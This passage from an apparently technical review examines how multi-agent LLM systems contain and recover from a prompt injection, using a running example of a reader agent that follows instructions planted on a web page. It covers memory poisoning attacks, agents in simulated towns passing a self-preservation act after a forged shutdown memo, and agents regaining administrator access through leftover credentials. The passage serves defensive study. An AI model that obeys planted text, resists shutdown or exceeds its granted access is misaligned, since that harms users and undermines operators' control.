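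The limit is hard to choose. Writing to 214 customers was what the sales manager wanted, and a breaker that trips on every large mailing soon becomes a nuisance. A breaker also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one action, such as a single email containing the whole customer list.

Experiments offer little help with these choices. The layer built by Xie and colleagues includes a breaker that limits how often an agent can resubmit a rejected message, but they did not test it separately. When the breaker trips, the layer drops claims still marked red and forwards those still marked yellow with a high-risk warning. This keeps the agents from getting stuck but lets doubtful claims through, so a hospital might prefer to stop the work instead.

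### Human approval

A person who must approve an action can stop it before it takes effect, without relying on a model. The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests that many deployed systems already have such a person, but it doesn't show how many errors these people catch. The tests of the claim-checking layer, INFA-Guard and CASPIAN don't show this either, because they measured automated checks.

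Like a reviewing agent, an approver must see the evidence, detect the error and object to it. A request that reads "Send 214 letters?" doesn't show the evidence, and the sales manager, who expects about that many letters, has no reason to refuse. If the request shows the 18% beside the relevant line of the carrier's page, the manager has a good chance of noticing the mistake. The software can show that line only if it has recorded where the figure came from, which is a practical reason for keeping something like the lineage graph.

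The number of approval requests also matters. A person who reviewed every alarm in the example of 10,000 runs would see nearly 60 false ones for each real one, and might well start approving requests out of habit. It makes more sense to require human approval only for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending the letters, and to let software handle the rest.

The Hugging Face incident is one real case, though it involved an alert, not a request for approval. OpenAI's responders found the message board two weeks before the attack, and the on-call staff let the run continue even though they had the relevant facts.

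## What remains after the source is removed

Suppose nobody stops the false rate in time. On Monday, the reader follows instructions planted on the carrier's page and records an 18% rate increase, and the mailer sends the 214 letters. On Wednesday, a customer complains, and an operator switches off the reader and deletes its one-line note from the shared memory.

The operator has contained the fault, because the reader can't pass on anything else. Recovery means finding and undoing the effects that the fault has already had, and that work has hardly begun. Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery", and name memory, files, credentials, delegated authority and newly created agents as places where effects can outlive their source. On Wednesday afternoon, the company assistant might still contain all of these:

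| Where the effect persists | What is left | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entries | The orchestrator's plan, which mentions "the 18% rise" | Correcting the plan and whatever agents wrote from it |
| Summaries | A weekly summary: "carrier rates up 18%, customers informed" | Rewriting it from the carrier's page |
| Files and code | 214 wrong costs, and a program that multiplies by 1.18 | Changing the program and recalculating from the old prices |
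| Credentials | The mailer's permission to write to these customers | Revoking it at the mail service |
| Spawned agents | A helper that answers customers' replies and started with a copy of the plan | Stopping it, or restarting it with a clean context |
| Decisions already acted on | 214 letters, and customers who have moved their orders elsewhere | Sending corrections, which may not bring the orders back |

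On Friday, the sales manager asks for next year's delivery budget. The analyst searches the shared memory for carrier rates and finds the weekly summary, which doesn't mention the reader or a web page. The summary looks like the company's own record, so the budget assumes 18%. On Wednesday, a search for "18%" would have found the summary, but not a stored cost of €59 that should have been €54.

### Entries that come back later

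In the Emergence AI towns, the first attack ran from the fourth day to the seventh. Inc. Russia reports that one agent tried the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science points out that someone checking right after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over. An agent can therefore reuse a stored address almost two days after an attack, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

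Decisions also lasted. In the Gemini town, agents responded to the forged shutdown memo within 78 minutes by passing an act to preserve their heritage. Over the next five days they approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. Retracting the memo would not have repealed any of them. An amendment needed the support of at least 70% of the living agents, so reversing one would presumably have taken another such vote.

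Controlled studies have mostly measured how easily false entries get into an agent's memory and what effects they have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews an attack that got its entries into memory up to 99.8% of the time for one model. When agents later retrieved such an entry, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations. The attack's overall success rate also depends on how often agents retrieve the entry, and it varied strongly with the model and the memory-management software.

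The attacker's text can persist without anyone deliberately saving it. The same review describes MemoryGraft, which poisons an agent's store of successful past tasks so that the agent imitates a harmful procedure when a similar task comes up. In the company assistant, the coder might save Monday's program as a template with 1.18 still in it.

The risk grows with the number of entries. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) gives a simple model in which each write to memory is poisoned with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody detects or deletes anything. The chance of at least one poisoned entry after *N* writes is then

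1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1%, the chance is 26% after 30 writes and 95% after 300. If the software kept only the latest 30 entries, the chance would stay at 26%, but the company would lose old entries it wanted to keep.

Summarising is a less reliable way to remove malicious instructions from memory. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested an attack aimed at the step in which an agent updates its memory. Cutting off old text, summarising it and ranking entries by relevance did not reliably remove the instructions. Summaries often damaged the self-copying instructions described earlier, but those had to survive being rewritten each time they passed to another agent. The instructions in this attack could persist in one agent's memory without spreading, and the attack targeted the rewriting step itself.

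Inspecting each memory entry as an agent writes it helps against openly harmful text. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that it is inadequate against fragments that look plausible separately and do harm only when an agent retrieves them together, and against entries that stay dormant until an ordinary event triggers them.

Most of these figures concern a single agent's memory. Yang and colleagues conclude that shared memory affects how long an attack persists, but they give no durations. *MemoryDojo* (2026) defines a measure that could show whether later agents retrieve the original false entry or something derived from it. Among later sessions in which an agent retrieves poison, it calculates the shares in which the agent retrieves only original entries, only copies or derived entries, or both. Suppose the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. Deleting the original entries would then protect at most 40% of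 those sessions, because the other 60% involve a copy or a derived entry.

### Does a late correction meet more resistance?

Xie and colleagues argue that a false claim becomes harder to correct as work proceeds, because each step builds on the ones before. They call this consensus inertia. Their evidence is the build-up of polluted material mentioned earlier, which they count in "polluted rounds" for interventions at three points. The last column shows what the count would be if every step before the intervention added one polluted round:

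| Step of intervention | Agent targeted | Polluted rounds | One per earlier step |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 | 3 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 | 5 |

These numbers don't show that agents resist correction, because Xie and colleagues measured only the amount of erroneous context that agents produced before the intervention. A later correction would raise that amount even if every agent then dropped the claim immediately. The targeted agent also changes between rows, and Xie and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor what the agents did after the correction.

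The claim may still be true, but it combines two ideas. A late correction has more to repair, because more agents and files contain the error, and it may also be less likely to persuade each agent. Xie and colleagues' spreading model includes only the growing number of agents that hold the error, since its correction rate *δ* doesn't depend on how long an agent has held it. If agents became more resistant to correction, *δ* would fall as work that depends on the error accumulated.

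An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would plant the same false claim in several hundred runs and deliver the same correction, with the same evidence, to the same agent at step 2, 4 or 6, chosen at random. Every run would continue for the same number of rounds after the correction. Researchers would count how many agents that held the claim drop it, and how often the final product is free of it. Runs without a correction would show how many agents drop the claim anyway.

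Late corrections also arrive in longer contexts, and length alone can make a model less reliable. To rule this out, the researchers would need control runs with equally long histories in which no agent had built on the claim. If agents resisted a late correction only when their own work depended on the claim, that would be good evidence for consensus inertia.

Existing results give only weak evidence about how delay affects a correction. In the debates that Becker and colleagues ran, a warning before the agents had committed to an answer worked better than a checker just before the vote, but the two also differed in content. In the DeepSeek town, the correction of the forged memo came early but spread poorly. In the Claude town, agents published a correction only after two days, when they had already built further ideas around the supposed threat. The towns ran on different models, so comparing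 them can't isolate the effect of delay.

### Finding what came from the false entry

Researchers have proposed ways to undo several of these effects, but Yang and colleagues find that the works they surveyed evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

An operator has to find the damage before repairing it. If the software records which earlier entries and messages an agent used to produce each new one, the operator can start at the reader's note and trace everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. In the company assistant, this includes the customer list, the program, the costs, the letters, the plan and the summary.

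Deleting every item based on the note would also discard correct work. The analyst took the 20-kilogram limit from the same note where the coder found the 18%, but the limit was correct, so the list of 214 customers is fine. A provenance record shows which items need rechecking, but not which are wrong.

The record can also have gaps. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and saves a note in its own words. The note then looks like one of the agent's own harmless memories. The paper proposes tying an entry's authority to its origin, so that rewriting the text can't make it more trusted. This would have marked the weekly summary as partly based on an outside page. The paper's rules have machine-checked guarantees, but like a signature, these don't show that a rate is correct.

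Xie and colleagues suggest using their lineage graph for the same purpose. Their software can replay old message logs, even from systems that ran without it, and reconstruct where a claim entered and which agents repeated it. They tested only how well the defence blocked claims during a run, so the share of descendants a replay would find is unknown. Like the live version, a replay would also miss anything that agents passed on only through files.

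### Rollback and compensating actions

The simplest way to undo the changes is to restore the shared memory to a copy from before the false note. This removes every entry there that derives from the note, including those that no record would have revealed. It also removes all the good work saved there since Monday. It doesn't affect anything outside the memory, such as the mail service or the helper's context.

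Repairing single items keeps the good work but allows new mistakes. If the operator changes the rate in the coder's program from 18% to 8% and runs it on the stored costs, a delivery listed at €59 becomes €63.72. The correct cost is €54, which the program can only compute from the original price of €50.

Some steps can't be reversed, so the system has to compensate for them instead. Database designers have long handled this with sagas, which split a job into steps and give each step a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this idea to multi-agent systems. Xie and colleagues cite it for an example in which a flight cancellation leaves parallel bookings in conflict, because the agents have no rollback and nothing checks the overall state.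 They don't report how often SagaLLM's method restores a correct state.

For the company assistant, the compensating action is a second letter with the right price. The company can't unsend the first letter, and a customer who has stopped reading won't see the correction. If the carrier's competitor already has the order, an apology may not win it back. A data leak would be worse. If the reader had sent the customer list to an outsider, the company could warn the customers and change any passwords involved, but the outsider would still have the names.

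The operator has to repair the shared memory before the mailer sends the corrections, because the mailer would write them from that memory. Otherwise the second letter may repeat the wrong price.

Xie and colleagues also use "rollback" to mean that their claim-checking layer returns a message to its sender. Their results for that step are about blocking, and aren't evidence that software can undo what agents have already done.

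### Revoking credentials

Revoking a credential stops its further use if the service checks for revocation at every call. A service that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept a revoked credential until it expires. Short lifetimes therefore limit the damage even when revocation fails.

An agent may also have passed its authority to another agent. If the helper uses the mailer's credential, revoking that credential stops both agents. If the helper has exchanged it for a new credential, the new one may keep working unless the service has a record of which credential it came from and revokes it too. Yang and colleagues list revoking authority that has already spread as an open problem. The benchmarks they audited offer little evidence on how a system removes access.

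Even complete revocation does not undo earlier effects. Letters that were sent stay sent, and any login that an agent created while it was authorized to do so remains. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access through leftovers of this kind from runs that had already ended.

### Repairing the memory itself

Some proposals would have the memory system find and remove poison. *MemSecBench* (2026) defines a successful repair as one that removes or corrects the malicious content and preserves the meaning of every harmless memory the agent needs. The benchmark follows the same false content from when an agent writes it, through its effect on the outside world, to its repair. Every combination of agent software and model it tested was vulnerable to memory attacks.

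DREAM, a repair method from *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), probes an agent's memories with weak cues to find entries that respond abnormally. An entry might, for example, compete unusually strongly for retrieval or fit poorly with related content. DREAM then makes the agent forget those entries. In a test with several agents and injected malicious information, the agents completed 92.96% of their tasks.

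That is encouraging, but a task success rate doesn't show how much of the poison DREAM removed. The poison may have been irrelevant to some of the tasks the agents completed. A false delivery rate would also be a hard case for this method, since 18% is plausible in an ordinary sentence and may produce the same response as 8%.

Yang and colleagues also list Self-Healing Memory Architectures (Walsh, van den Hengel and Roberts, 2026) and Governed Shared Memory (Margalit and colleagues, 2026) among the defences that control stored information, but give no recovery results for either. They generally expect such controls to work best when the relevant information passes through them and its security labels can be trusted. Information that an agent has rewritten is harder to govern, as are effects outside the controlled system, such as a sent letter or a leaked list, which memory repair cannot undo.

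A cleaned memory can also be reinfected. *Share-Borne AI Virus* designed its largest simulations, with 30 people each, so that two to six independent documents could carry the attack to any given assistant. If an owner cleaned an assistant's memory and deleted one of these documents, another could still bring the instruction back. Cleaning one assistant at a time may therefore fail, though the simulations don't measure how common such overlaps are in real offices.

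### How long to keep checking

Yang and colleagues say that recovery should end with a check that the system has regained the property it was meant to protect, such as correct prices in every letter. One clean run isn't enough to show this. If a remaining entry affects 2% of tasks, the chance that 50 tasks in a row look normal is still about 36%, and it falls below 5% only at 149 tasks.

An operator who knows what the false entry said can test faster by asking for work that depends on it, such as the delivery budget. But if nobody knows what triggers a dormant entry, the operator can only keep watching, and one day of watching would have missed the return after 46 hours.
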